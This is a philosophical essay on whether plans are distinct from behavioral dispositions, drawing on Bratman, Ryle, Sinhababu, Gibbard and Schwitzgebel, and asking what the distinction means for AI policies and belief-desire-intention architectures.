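# Plans and Behavioral Dispositions: Whether the Distinction Is Principled, and What It Means for AI

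## The question and the terms it needs

A behavioral disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, whether or not those circumstances ever arise. A plan is, roughly, a decision that someone has made and keeps until the time comes to act on it. Philosophers disagree about how fundamental the difference is. Some hold that a plan is a distinct kind of mental state, with a role in a person's thinking that no mere tendency has. Others hold that when we say someone has a plan, a belief, or a wish, we are describing a pattern in what that person does and would do. The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence, because engineers train systems that act on their own for long periods, and people readily describe those systems as having plans. It also arises in ethics, where one theory treats the judgment that one ought to do something as a kind of plan to do it.

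A thermostat switches the heating on when the room cools to 18 degrees. A woman walking home always turns left at the bakery out of habit, usually with her mind on something else. A man at his desk has decided to leave at noon. A conditional is true in each case: if the room cools to 18 degrees, the heating comes on; if the woman reaches the bakery, she turns left; if noon comes, the man leaves. Someone who knew only these conditionals could predict all three events about equally well. Yet most people would say that only the man has a plan. What does he have that the woman and the thermostat lack?

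The difference may be that he considered the question and settled it, though people settle plenty of things without considering them, and the woman may once have compared routes with some care. Or perhaps his decision affects the rest of his morning in a way that her turn at the bakery doesn't affect hers. He turns down a meeting at 12:15, starts looking for his coat at ten to, and would leave earlier if he heard that his train was running early. It may also be that more conditional statements are true of him, and that people call a disposition a plan once it gets complicated enough.

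### Attitudes and dispositions

Believing, wanting and intending are propositional attitudes: mental states directed at a content, which a "that" clause usually expresses. In the stock example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Galileo believes that the earth moves. Other people can share that belief, or can hope or fear that the earth moves, so the attitude and its content vary separately. Philosophers also sort attitudes by direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. Plans have the same direction of fit as desires. If the man is still at his desk at one o'clock, he has failed to carry out his plan, but the plan was not false.

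However, direction of fit does not separate the three cases. When the room's temperature differs from the thermostat's setting, the room changes to match the setting. By that measure, the setting looks rather like a desire.

The standard example of a disposition is the fragility of a glass. The glass is fragile even when nobody drops it, and it may stay fragile for a century without breaking. Philosophers usually describe a disposition by a stimulus (the glass is struck) and a manifestation (it breaks), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains. On the simplest analysis, an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C came about.

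Many philosophers think that analysis is too simple. If the glass were wrapped in packing material, it would not break if struck, though it seems as fragile as before. Conversely, a styrofoam dish is not disposed to break when struck, but it would break if struck within earshot of a man who hates the sound of styrofoam and will tear the dish apart as soon as he hears it. The same problem arises in the office example. If someone locks the door, it is no longer true that the man inside would leave if noon came, though he has not changed his mind. If a fire drill is scheduled for noon, a colleague with no thought of leaving would leave the building then. So the three "if" sentences do not settle what dispositions there are, let alone who has a plan.

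Dispositions also differ in how many ways they show themselves. In *The Concept of Mind*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) called some of them single-track because they show themselves in nearly the same way each time, as with the brittleness of glass or a smoker's habit of lighting a pipe. The thermostat and the turn at the bakery both fit that description. But most of the dispositions that interest people in one another can show themselves in an open-ended variety of ways, and philosophers call these many-track or multi-track. Ryle observed that to convey the particular pride of her heroine in *Pride and Prejudice*, Jane Austen had to show what she did, said, thought and felt in a thousand different situations, because no one type of reaction made up that pride. Daniel Dennett's essay *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* gives the example of a bank statement, which expresses the bank's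 disposition to honor payments up to a certain sum, charge certain fees, release cash from its machines on request, and so on through a huge system of interlocked conditionals.

Ryle also distinguished habits from intelligent capacities. Someone walking along a pavement out of habit pays no attention to each step. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark and a high wind watches each step, is ready for emergencies, and drops a technique that fails. Exercising an intelligent capacity changes how the person performs next time, whereas a habit is repeated the same way. Ryle counted both as dispositions. Someone who agrees with him can therefore grant that the woman at the bakery and the man at his desk differ a good deal, and still deny that the man has anything more than dispositions. So explaining how plans differ from habits may not settle whether they differ from dispositions.

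### Functional roles, plans and policies

The functional role of a state consists of what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states in a larger system. The man's decision resulted from his thinking about the afternoon. It leads him to look for his coat, and when the timetable changes, it combines with his belief about the train to produce a new departure time. A functional role belongs to a state inside the man, whereas a disposition belongs to the whole man, since it concerns what he would do. The two main theories of attitudes differ over which of these defines an attitude. According to dispositionalism, to have an attitude is to have a certain dispositional profile, which is the whole set of tendencies to act, feel and think that is typical of someone with that attitude. According to representationalism, it is to have an internal representation that plays the right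 functional role. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the first kind of view superficial and the second deep. It uses "superficial" not as a criticism but to mean that the view doesn't assume any particular machinery inside the head.

A plan is a state that settles what to do and then guides further reasoning and action. Michael Bratman's theory of intention gives the best-known account of that guidance. The definition is deliberately loose, because the dispute is over how much settling and guiding a state must do to count as a plan. A generous reading could include even a thermostat, since its dial settles a temperature and guides the boiler.

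In machine learning, a "policy" is a rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities for actions, for each situation a system can be in. The thermostat's policy is to turn the heating on at 18 degrees or below and off otherwise. A language model's policy takes the text so far as its situation and gives probabilities for the next piece of text. Two systems that act the same way in every situation have the same policy, even if one looks up its actions in a table and the other computes them by a long search through possible futures. It is also not easy to tell from the actions which method a system uses. A simple program that learns tic-tac-toe by trial and error will eventually set traps several moves deep for a shortsighted opponent, although on each turn it only compares stored scores for the positions it could reach with its next move.

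Game theorists use an object with the same structure, called a strategy, which they define as a complete contingent plan. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes give the example of a friend who plays a game in your place. Your instructions are a strategy if the friend knows exactly what to do in every circumstance that could come up. Formally, a player's strategy is a function s: H → A, where H is the set of possible histories of play before the game ends, A is the set of the player's actions, and s(h) must be an action available to the player after history h. With "situation" in place of "history", the formula describes a policy with no randomness.

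*Sequential Games* (2026), part of a textbook from Bocconi University, gives two readings of this function. It can describe how a player would behave at every point or what the player plans to do at every point. The readings coincide for a player who would always carry out the plan. A small game from the same chapters shows how much they can differ. A referee puts a dollar on the table. Player 1 may take it, which ends the game, or leave it. If player 1 leaves it, the referee adds a second dollar and player 2 may take both, and so on up to four dollars. Player 1 has two options at each of the first and third turns, and so has 2 × 2 = 4 strategies. Two of them begin by taking the first dollar. They differ only in what player 1 does at the third turn, which the game never reaches under either strategy.

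These two strategies make sense as descriptions of behavior, because there may well be a fact about what player 1 would do at the third turn if the game somehow got there. But they are odd as plans, because a strategy in the mathematical sense specifies a move for every turn the player might have, and human plans have gaps. Hardly anyone who has decided to grab the first dollar also decides what to do after leaving it.

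Some game theorists have concluded that the formalism needs two objects instead of one. Battigalli, Di Tillio and Samet point out that players do not delegate their moves to devices that execute a strategy mechanically, and infer that a player's plan can only be a set of beliefs about the player's own behavior. Battigalli and De Vito, in *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games*, build a model on these lines. They separate what a player does at each point from what the player expects to do, and use the model to distinguish intentional from unintentional behavior. Such beliefs may not be enough for a plan, since a man can be quite sure that he will lose his temper at dinner without planning to.

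A trained AI system is much closer to the device that these authors set aside. Training produces a mapping from situations to actions, and running the system means computing that mapping. The question is pressing for AI because this mapping has the same form as a plan. If the mapping is already a plan, then every system with a policy has a complete plan, and so does the thermostat. If a plan requires something more, then we cannot tell from the mapping alone whether a system has one, and we need to specify what else is required and how to look for it.

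### What hangs on the answer for ethics

Planning expressivism is the philosopher Allan Gibbard's theory of what people are doing when they make normative judgments, judgments about what someone ought to do or has reason to do. In *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, Gibbard (2007) proposes that to think about what one ought to do is to think about what to do. To judge that you ought to help a stranger, for example, is to settle on helping, not to believe a special kind of fact that no science could detect. On this view, a full scientific account of the helper would include the decision to help but no further fact that the decision was right. Questions about what one ought to do are still real and important, but we answer them by deciding what to do.

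If judging is planning, anything that has plans makes judgments. If every disposition were also a plan, a thermostat would judge on every cold evening that the heating ought to be on, and few people would keep a theory that implied this. An expressivist therefore needs a line between plans and other dispositions. Gibbard relies on such a line when he says that dogs chase squirrels and bark at intruders without addressing any question of what to do, and that people, too, act much of the time from habit or emotion.

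He also treats crediting people with plans as interpretation, which he distinguishes from both psychology and ethics. When he says that a woman thinks she ought to help, he is interpreting what goes on in her as that thought. The thought can still be real, since an interpretation can be right or wrong. But if the line between plans and other dispositions depended on who was interpreting, and for what purpose, then whether an AI system had made a normative judgment might depend on that too. Someone who takes normative judgments to be beliefs avoids this result but faces a similar question about what counts as a belief.

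### Three tests of a principled distinction

People who ask whether the line between plans and dispositions is principled can have different things in mind. Three demands are worth keeping apart.

One requirement for a principled distinction is that it mark a difference in the system itself. This is hard to apply because philosophers disagree about whether even simple dispositions depend only on the things that have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a dead electrical wire attached to a device that makes the wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire will conduct if touched, and some philosophers accept that it is live while the device is attached. David Lewis held that dispositions depend only on what a thing is like in itself. On that view the attached wire is dead, because an exact duplicate without the device is dead.

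A second demand is that the distinction support different predictions or explanations. If all anyone knows about the man is that he tends to get up at noon, the refused meeting comes as a surprise; if he has a plan, it is what one would expect. (A dispositionalist will reply that a rich enough many-track disposition covers the meeting too.)

The third is that the distinction not shift with the interests of whoever applies it. Eric Schwitzgebel, a contemporary dispositionalist, accepts some shifting of this kind when we ascribe beliefs. Hardly anyone fits the typical profile of a belief perfectly, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that the person ascribing the belief must judge how close a match is needed, which varies with context.

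A distinction can meet one of these demands and fail another. If thermostats are sorted by whether their internal wires are red or blue, the difference is in the devices and does not depend on who sorts them, but it does not help predict when the heating will come on. They could instead be sorted into quick and slow. Some respond to a temperature change in twenty seconds and others in four minutes, which is a real difference in the devices and helps predict how warm a room will get. But the cutoff between quick and slow depends on whether the buyer is heating a greenhouse of seedlings or a hallway, even though the response times do not. A cutoff that depends on the buyer's purpose is also different from a blurred one, because a single buyer with a single purpose could still find a few thermostats hard to place.

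## What planning theory says plans do

Bratman (1987) set out his planning theory of intention in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. On this theory, an intention is a mental state as basic as a belief or a desire, and is usually part of a larger plan. By a "plan" he means the mental state of having a plan. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, distinguishes that state from the abstract object that might describe it, such as a partial function from circumstances to actions. A game theorist's strategy and a machine's policy are also functions from circumstances to actions, but they specify an action for every circumstance. Such a function alone is not a plan in Bratman's sense, because someone has to be in the state of having it. The theory explains that state by what it does.

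In his view, people need such states for two reasons. Thinking takes time, so it helps to settle some matters before the moment of action. People also have to coordinate their actions with those of other people and with their own later actions.

### One plan, clause by clause

Suppose Ruth decides at breakfast to drive to a meeting across town at three o'clock. Her brother has asked for the car that afternoon to move a sofa, and she would like to help him.

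Her intention controls her conduct. When she sees that it is twenty past two, she will normally set off, or at least try to. Even a very strong desire need not have that effect. *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu 2013) quotes Bratman's example of a man who wants above all to go to the Tanner library at noon. When noon comes, he may still be wondering whether to go to a concert instead.

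The intention also resists reconsideration. Ruth could reopen the matter at any time, but by default she doesn't. By lunchtime she has reserved a parking space and promised a colleague a lift, so other arrangements depend on her driving. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman distinguishes the kinds of new information she might get. If she learns that the car won't start, she has to think again, because she cannot rationally intend to do what she believes she can't do. If she learns of one more reason to drive, she doesn't need to reconsider. A doubled parking fee is a harder case. If Ruth stopped to reconsider, she might reasonably switch to the train. But reconsidering would take time and upset her other arrangements, which might outweigh the savings. It is then reasonable for her to drive, even though she would reasonably have done something else if she had reconsidered.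 Bratman considers this result central to the idea that intending is a commitment.

Ruth's plan is partial. At breakfast she did not decide when to leave, which road to take or whether to buy gas on the way. These gaps are specific questions for her to think about later, and she can leave each one open until she needs an answer.

The plan also rules out options that conflict with it. Ruth does not consider lending her brother the car from two to five, though she will consider lending it at six. The more of the plan she has filled in, the more it excludes. If she had decided only to be at the meeting, she could have lent the car and taken the train. Similarly, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, note that a plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to pay cash for a book, but not with a plan merely to buy the book. They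 add that plans supply assumptions for further reasoning. Ruth can arrange to meet a friend near the venue at half past four because she assumes she will be there.

Finally, plans are subject to two norms, both of which hold only other things being equal. Strong consistency requires that a person be able to carry out all of her plans together if her beliefs are true. Desires do not have to meet this requirement. Ruth can sensibly want to drive to the meeting and want her brother to have the car at the same time, but she is irrational if she intends both while knowing that there is only one car. Means-end coherence requires her to fill in the steps of her plan by the time she believes they are needed. She violates it if she still intends to drive at twenty past two and has done nothing about an empty tank.

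### Aiming without intending

Bratman's video-game argument in *Two Faces of Intention* gives a reason to think that a plan is more than a goal someone is pursuing. Bratman presents it as an argument against the view that anyone who does something intentionally must also intend to do it.

A man playing a hard video game is trying to guide a missile into a target. He doubts that he will succeed, but he is skilled and hits it. He hits the target intentionally, and so far nothing rules out saying that he also intended to hit it.

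Next he plays two such games at once, one with each hand. He hits target 1 and misses target 2. He still hits target 1 intentionally, since missing target 2 doesn't make that success an accident. If it follows that he intends to hit target 1, he must also intend to hit target 2, because he tries just as hard to hit it, with the same skill and the same low confidence.

Now suppose that the games are linked and he knows it. He gets a reward for hitting either target, but if he is about to hit both at once, the machines shut down, so he cannot hit both. He judges that the better odds of hitting one of them outweigh the risk of a shutdown, so he tries to hit each. He hits target 1, again intentionally. If hitting it intentionally required an intention to hit it, then by symmetry he also intended to hit target 2, and he had two intentions that he knew he could not carry out together. That would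 be irrational, but his way of playing was sensible. Bratman concludes that he intended to hit neither target, although he was aiming at each.

Bratman argues that the player hit target 1 intentionally, in reply to the objection that all he did intentionally was hit one of the two. The player's view of target 1 guided his attempt on it, and seeing it hit ended the attempt, unlike the case of someone with a single gun who fires at two targets standing close together. Going for both targets gives the player the best chance of the reward, but he can try for each without intending to hit each. This answers the further objection that he has an excellent reason to form both intentions.

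If the argument is sound, a system can track a target, correct its errors and stop when it succeeds, all without planning to hit the target. The argument rests on the premise that intentions must be consistent in a way that aims need not be. Someone who rejects that premise can say that the player has two incompatible intentions and that nothing is wrong with this. The premise is plausible because Ruth and the player can use their states differently. Ruth arranges her afternoon around being at the meeting, but the player would be foolish to arrange anything around having hit target 1.

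### Whether the role is only a larger disposition

Every clause of this role describes a tendency. Ruth tends to set off when the time comes, to leave the matter closed, to work out how to get there, and to pass over options that need the car. In Sinhababu's restatement of the theory, a person who intends to do something has a conduct-controlling disposition to do it, is disposed not to deliberate further without new and relevant information, and is disposed to deliberate about means. *Intentions in tension* (Tolvanen 2019), a master's thesis on attempts to reduce intentions to other states, also describes much of the 1987 account as dispositions. Bratman himself says that someone with an intention is normally disposed not to reconsider it, and he makes this a defining feature of intention. He adds that plans stay closed mostly out of habit, because nobody can stop to deliberate about whether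 to deliberate every time something changes. So a plan begins to look like one of Ryle's many-track dispositions.

A planning theorist can reply that most of these tendencies concern reasoning, not outward behavior. This separates plans from behavioral dispositions, if those are tendencies to act. It also excludes the thermostat, which does not reason about how to reach 18 degrees. But it does not separate plans from dispositions in general, since dispositionalists such as Schwitzgebel include tendencies to think and feel in the profile of an attitude. The reply also assumes that we can tell which of a system's processes are reasoning. With an unfamiliar machine, that may be as hard to settle as whether it has plans.

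A better reply is that the tendencies have a common cause. Ruth acquired all of them at breakfast, when she made up her mind. If, at one o'clock, the organizers cancel the meeting, she will lose them all together. The car will be free for other uses, the choice of road will no longer matter, and she won't notice when twenty past two passes. Unrelated tendencies would be unlikely to come and go together, but a single state that produces them all would explain why these do.

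A dispositionalist can accept that the tendencies have a common cause but deny that this cause is the plan. Similarly, a glass's structure explains why it breaks, but one can still hold that being fragile is a matter of what the glass would do. Even so, a common cause would be a difference in the system itself, and it would support the prediction that removing that one state should remove all the tendencies. Whether people have such a state is an empirical question. According to Tolvanen, both sides in the debate over reduction can describe intentions as collections of dispositions, but they disagree about which mental states underlie those dispositions.

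### Desires and beliefs in place of plans

Reductionists say that the underlying states are desires and beliefs. In *Humean Intentions* (1998), which Tolvanen sets out in detail, the philosopher Michael Ridge defines intending with four conditions. A person intends to do A if and only if:

- she desires to do A;
- she does not believe that doing A is beyond her control;
- the desire is predominant, meaning that she has no equally strong or stronger desire for something that she thinks she could do but would have to give up in order to do A;
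- she desires not to deliberate any more about whether to do A unless new, relevant information comes to light.

Ridge added the last condition, which is supposed to make the matter settled, to answer Bratman. Sinhababu is a reductionist too, but he thinks the condition gives a false picture of what planning is like. Desires draw attention to whatever bears on their satisfaction, so a desire not to deliberate would make Ruth keep checking whether she had started again. And a person with a free afternoon who doesn't mind thinking the matter over some more would have no intention at all. Tolvanen points out that Ridge counts a mere disposition to be pleased at some piece of news as a desire for it, and that being pleased not to deliberate needn't stop anyone from deliberating. More generally, if "desire" covers nearly every disposition, the claim that intentions consist of desires and beliefs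 adds little to the claim that they consist of dispositions.

Sinhababu builds an intention from one desire and one belief. Ruth desires to be at the meeting. She believes that a certain situation will arise (twenty past two, with the car outside) and that driving off then would make her more likely to be at the meeting. If she came to believe that the situation had arisen, the desire and the belief would cause her to start driving without further practical reasoning. He says this is sufficient for intending and that human intentions are in fact built this way.

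He then explains each part of Bratman's role separately. Desires explain conduct control because they motivate action. They also direct attention, as when people who are locked out of their homes work out a way in that they could have thought of years before. Ruth thinks about roads for the same reason. Her failure to keep reconsidering needs no special explanation, because people rarely reconsider their beliefs without a prompt either. He attributes the filtering of options to beliefs about what one will do. Sinhababu imagines Mike, who at eight in the morning has no wish to go to the library but believes that at noon he will form the intention to go and will act on it. Mike won't seriously consider doing anything at noon that he can't do at the library, so he is filtering his options without having the intention. If ordinary filtering works the same way, the tendencies that belong to a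 human plan have at least two causes, desires and beliefs, which usually occur together.

He also claims that his theory better explains plans that fail. For example, Susie has decided to leave Robert tonight, and she knows exactly how he will plead with her. When he does, she changes her mind, although she has learned nothing new. On his account, this happens because seeing and hearing Robert strengthens her desire for him in a way that foreseeing the scene did not.

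Planning theorists raise two cases that reductionists struggle to explain. In one, which Tolvanen recounts, a driver heading for San Francisco has equally good reasons for taking Route 101 and Route 280, and simply picks 101. His reasons are still evenly balanced, but turning off for 280 would now go against his decision. Ridge's definition implies that he intends to take neither road, since neither desire predominates. Sinhababu could say that the driver now believes he will take 101, but the driver seems to have no grounds for this belief other than his decision.

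In the other case, from *Two Faces of Intention*, a cyclist plans to stop at a bookstore on the way home. He knows that he tends to go onto automatic pilot while riding, so he doesn't believe that he will stop. He still ought not to promise to be home at a time that leaves no room for the bookstore. If his plan keeps him from making that promise, a belief that he will stop can't explain why, because he has no such belief. Sinhababu can reply that where the belief is weak, the filtering is weak too. His example is Tanya, who switches between vodka and tequila several times on her way to the bar. That reply fits Tanya, but the cyclist lacks the belief because he is forgetful, not because he is wavering.

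The cyclist is also a problem for the view that an intention is a kind of belief. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, identify intending to do something with believing, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. A student who says "I am going to fail this exam" may be predicting it from how little he has studied. But if he believes it because he thinks failing is worthwhile, perhaps to impress someone, his belief is an intention. One attraction of this view is that it explains why plans have to be consistent, since beliefs have to be. But Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, lists Bratman and Sarah Paul among those who deny that intending to do something even requires believing that one will do it.

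Marušić and Schwenkler hold that evidence of difficulty need not undermine a practical belief, because a person can find ways around the difficulty. The cyclist could tie a ribbon to the handlebars and then believe that he will stop. But he seems to have had the plan before he thought of the ribbon. Another solution would be to require only a belief that one will probably do the thing. Bratman considers making this change to Paul Grice's theory that an intention is partly a belief, and objects that intentions would then no longer combine. Suppose Ruth thinks she has a 70 percent chance of getting to a meeting and, independently, a 70 percent chance of getting to a concert that evening. Her chance of getting to both is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent. She could then rationally intend each but not both, which would defeat the purpose of combining intentions into a plan.

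### Whether being subject to a norm is a fact about the system

Planning theorists have another reply to the objection that the role is only a set of dispositions: plans are subject to rational norms, and dispositions are not. Ruth makes a mistake if she keeps her plan to drive and also promises her brother the car, whereas a glass that fails to break when struck has made no mistake. According to a review of Bratman's later book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he regards such norms as part of what plans are.

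It is partly a fact about Ruth that she is subject to these norms. Her plans are mostly consistent, and when she notices a conflict she does something about it. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, says that planning involves being guided by norms, which is more than happening to conform to them. But noticing and removing conflicts are further tendencies, so this does not yet answer the objection. The claim that Ruth makes a mistake if she leaves a conflict in place would answer it. That claim requires more than an ability to detect conflicts. A calendar program flags double bookings, but nobody calls the program irrational when someone accepts two appointments for the same hour.

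In 1984 Bratman gave a pragmatic reason why the norm applies to people. They form plans largely to coordinate, and inconsistent plans work badly for that purpose. On this explanation, whether the norm applies to Ruth depends on her needs as well as on how her mind works. A creature with the same internal organization but no need to coordinate anything might not be subject to it.

By 2017 Bratman thought the pragmatic reasons needed a supplement, because they do not fully explain the norms' force in a particular case. Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny had each published papers calling such requirements a myth, and Kolodny had described what they demand as "psychic tidiness". Bratman's supplement is that the norms track conditions under which a planning agent governs itself. Someone must still judge that self-governance gives the agent a reason to comply. So the norms distinguish Ruth from a glass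 only through a claim about what she has reason to do. This is especially awkward for an expressivist such as Gibbard, because if having a plan partly consists in being subject to an "ought", and judging that someone ought to do something is itself planning, then the theory explains plans in terms of plans. The common cause is a better candidate than the norms for a difference in the system itself.

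### A machine with a store of plans

Someone could build a machine with states that play this role without first settling these disputes about human psychology. Sinhababu limits his reduction to human beings and grants that engineers could follow Bratman and make artificial intelligences whose intentions do not consist of beliefs and desires. Bratman, Israel and Pollack had already published a high-level design for one in 1988.

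Bratman and colleagues' design stores beliefs, desires and intentions separately, and groups the intentions into plans. It also has a plan library, which holds recipes for getting things done. The library is more like a set of beliefs, since a robot may have a recipe for replacing a picture tube without intending to replace one. Bratman and colleagues use the word "plan" only for what the agent has adopted.

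Several processes work on these stores. A means-end reasoner proposes ways to complete each partial plan, and an opportunity analyzer proposes options when something in the environment changes. A compatibility filter checks all these options against the adopted plans and passes on only those that fit. Deliberation weighs the remaining options and adds its decision to the store of intentions. The filter saves effort only if it takes much less computation than deliberation, so it might check only whether two activities overlap in time and place, which would sometimes let a conflict through or block a harmless option. A filter override runs alongside it and holds a set of conditions under which an incompatible option goes to deliberation anyway and the existing plan is reconsidered. If Ruth worked like this, her brother's request would enter through the opportunity analyzer, fail the filter,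 and never reach deliberation unless it met one of her override's conditions.

Bratman and colleagues illustrate the override with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie brings a new picture tube to fix a faulty display. In one version, it finds that someone has merely turned the contrast down. The override triggers, and Rosie reconsiders and saves the price of a tube. In another, the old tube turns out to be repairable. Rosie reconsiders and chooses the repair, but the improvement is too small to justify the deliberation. In a third, Rosie finds a spare tube of a different type and carries on without reconsidering. Carrying on is a mistake if the spare is better and comparing the two would have been easy, but it is sensible if the comparison would have kept Rosie from more important work. No setting of the override gets all such cases right, because adjusting it to avoid wasted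 deliberation increases the risk of missed opportunities. If a machine could deliberate only when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change, it might as well skip the deliberation and take the new option.

Engineers call such designs belief-desire-intention architectures. According to *Planning Agents*, the first one implemented was the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Georgeff and Lansky described in 1987. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe beliefs, desires and intentions as the system's informational, motivational and deliberative states, respectively.

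An engineer can find out whether a machine built to this design plans to replace the tube by looking in the store. If she deletes the entry, the means-end reasoner stops proposing ways to fit the tube, the filter stops blocking options that conflict with fitting it, and the robot no longer tries to do the job. These tendencies have a common cause, the stored entry, because the designers built the machine that way. A state with the right effects is a plan whether or not it is labeled as one, and a file named "intentions" that no filter or reasoner ever used would contain no plans. Looking for plans in a language model therefore takes experiments that test the effects of its internal states.

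The design does not settle whether the norms apply to Rosie. If the store contains two incompatible plans, the designers have probably made an error. On Bratman's pragmatic account, whether Rosie has also made one depends on whether a repair robot has needs of its own that consistent plans would serve.

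## Attitudes as dispositions

Dispositionalists can accept everything that planning theorists observe about Ruth's morning. On the dispositionalist view, anyone with enough tendencies like hers has a plan, whatever else is true of them. Most of the arguments for and against the view concern belief, but both sides expect the results to apply to intentions too.

### Why belief and desire come as a pair

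Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, quotes Ryle's description of a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. The skater says so without hesitation, objects when someone denies it, and draws conclusions from it. He also skates warily, shudders, imagines disasters, and warns other people. An onlooker could see only some of this, yet many readers took Ryle for a behaviorist, someone who holds that talk about the mind is really talk about outward behavior. Owens (2014), in *A Defence of Dispositionalism*, argues that this misreading did lasting damage because philosophers who rejected behaviorism thought they had refuted dispositionalism too.

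Roderick Chisholm raised one of the best objections to behaviorism. Suppose Geronimo believes that his aunt will arrive at the railroad terminal in twenty-five minutes. He is disposed to go there only if he wants to meet her and is not too confused about the way. If he is avoiding her, the same belief will keep him at home. So the belief alone does not correspond to any particular list of actions.

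*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's 1984 definitions of desire and belief. In paraphrase, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that thing, together with one's other beliefs, were true. Each definition mentions the other state because behavior constrains only the combination of the two. A woman who leaves home with an umbrella may believe that it will rain and want to stay dry, or believe that it will be sunny and want some shade. Opening it when the sun comes out would favor the second explanation, but that explanation still combines a belief with a desire. The logician Ruth Barcan Marcus's 1990 definition of belief also refers to desires. On her account, someone believes that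 a state of affairs obtains if, given her desires, needs and surroundings, she is disposed to act as if it did.

The two definitions are circular, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace talk about minds with talk about behavior. *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable* (Schlosser, 2020) describes the standard solution, a Ramsey sentence, which is built by writing out the whole theory of belief and desire and replacing those two words with variables. The result begins roughly like this: there are states B and D such that a system in both acts in ways that would satisfy D if B were true. This defines both states at once, by how they relate to each other and to action, and uses no mental vocabulary. Schlosser argues that a behaviorist can use this method too, provided the variables may stand for whatever underlies the dispositions. The theory then refers to inner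 states again, but doesn't describe them.

Stalnaker also defines only belief and desire, not intention. Bratman's video-game player aims at a target without intending to hit it, while a man who has decided to leave at noon does intend to leave. Stalnaker's definitions describe both only as having desires and acting on them. A dispositionalist needs a richer description to tell them apart.

### Profiles and partial matches

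Schwitzgebel offers a dispositional account of belief. He isn't trying to define mental states in nonmental terms, so he can mention experiences, desires and other beliefs when he describes a belief without worrying about circularity. His usual example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Someone who has it will go to the fridge for a beer, offer one to a thirsty guest, feel surprise if the fridge turns out to be empty, and be ready to conclude that there is beer in the house. The belief's dispositional profile includes behavior, experience and thought, and no single tendency is necessary or sufficient.

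In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, Schwitzgebel (2012) extends the account to attitudes in general, including love of baseball, fear of nuclear war and the intention to move to Hawaii. He compares attitudes to personality traits. An extravert enjoys parties, talks a lot and likes meeting strangers, and it would be odd to ask whether he also has the extraversion itself. Schwitzgebel calls the typical profile a stereotype because its contents depend on what people would regard as characteristic of the attitude.

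The tendencies hold only when other things are equal. If Joe is stingy, he may deny that he has any beer, and if speaking would set off a bomb, he will keep quiet. Neither counts against his believing that the beer is there. Schwitzgebel excuses such failures because they occur only in special circumstances. Without the bomb, Joe would again do most of what a believer would do. But if Joe denies having beer and isn't lying or confused by the question, he will probably depart from the profile in many other ways, and the natural conclusion is that he doesn't know about the beer.

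Critics worry that a dispositionalist could excuse anything this way. In a 2017 discussion, Schwitzgebel called this a source of concern about his own account. He gave the pragmatic answer that people may set aside a class of cases as abnormal if the generalization remains useful without them.

Some mismatches have no excuse and still do not mean that the person lacks the attitude. Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. Over lunch she sincerely denies it, and she deplores the parenting of a friend whose daughter uses drugs. But when her son comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she is afraid and sees through his excuses, and in a certain mood she would tell her therapist that he smokes. According to Schwitzgebel, while she is busy with a client's account and not thinking about her son, she is in between believing and not believing that he smokes. A low degree of confidence, such as 60 percent,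 does not describe her, because she is quite confident that he smokes in some situations and quite confident that he doesn't in others. On his view, once someone has described how she is disposed to act, feel and think, there is no further fact about what she really believes. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore, 2023) identifies the treatment of such cases as Schwitzgebel's main argument for his view.

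### Intending, and half intending, to move

The profile for an intention to move to another city could be extended indefinitely, but its main parts are easy to list. Suppose Nadia intends to move from Boston to Chicago in September. She looks at apartments there, tells her landlord that she won't renew her lease, and says "Chicago" when someone asks where she will be at Thanksgiving. She feels a little nostalgic on her usual walk by the river, and she would be dismayed to hear that the job in Chicago had fallen through. She wonders how to ship the piano but no longer wonders whether to go. When a friend suggests a weekly dinner through the winter, she doesn't treat it as an option. These last tendencies make up much of the role that Bratman assigns to plans. On the dispositional account, that role is one part of a larger profile.

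Nadia has not told her boss, because people at her firm who give notice early lose their bonus. That gap is excused.

Her neighbor Tom says that he is moving to Chicago too, and he isn't lying. He keeps a folder of apartment listings and likes to picture himself by the lake. But he has agreed to coach a children's soccer team in Boston next season, he has already ordered a turkey for Thanksgiving there, and it has never occurred to him to do anything about his lease. On Monday he works out the commute from his future apartment while talking to Nadia, and on Tuesday he chooses paint for his current one. He isn't undecided in the ordinary sense, since he never compares the two cities, and no special circumstance explains why he acts as if he were staying in so many parts of his life.

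A planning theorist might say either that Tom is irrational because he has two plans that cannot both succeed, or that he has no plan to move and only talks as if he did. A dispositionalist doesn't have to choose between these and can say that Tom half intends to move, and that anyone who knows all of these tendencies knows everything about his intention. His sister will probably still press him for a yes or no. Schwitzgebel expects this too, because he thinks profiles partly express how we think people ought to behave, and we push one another to fit them.

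Which parts of a profile matter most depends on the reason for asking. The soccer club needs to know whether to look for another coach, so for its purposes Tom isn't moving. A friend wondering why he has been so cheerful might reasonably say that he is planning to move. Schwitzgebel stresses that in such cases the mental state stays the same and only the best description of it varies. But in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (2021), he argues for a standard on which sincere endorsement is not enough for belief, because a believer must also act accordingly. By that standard, the coaching counts for more than the folder of listings.

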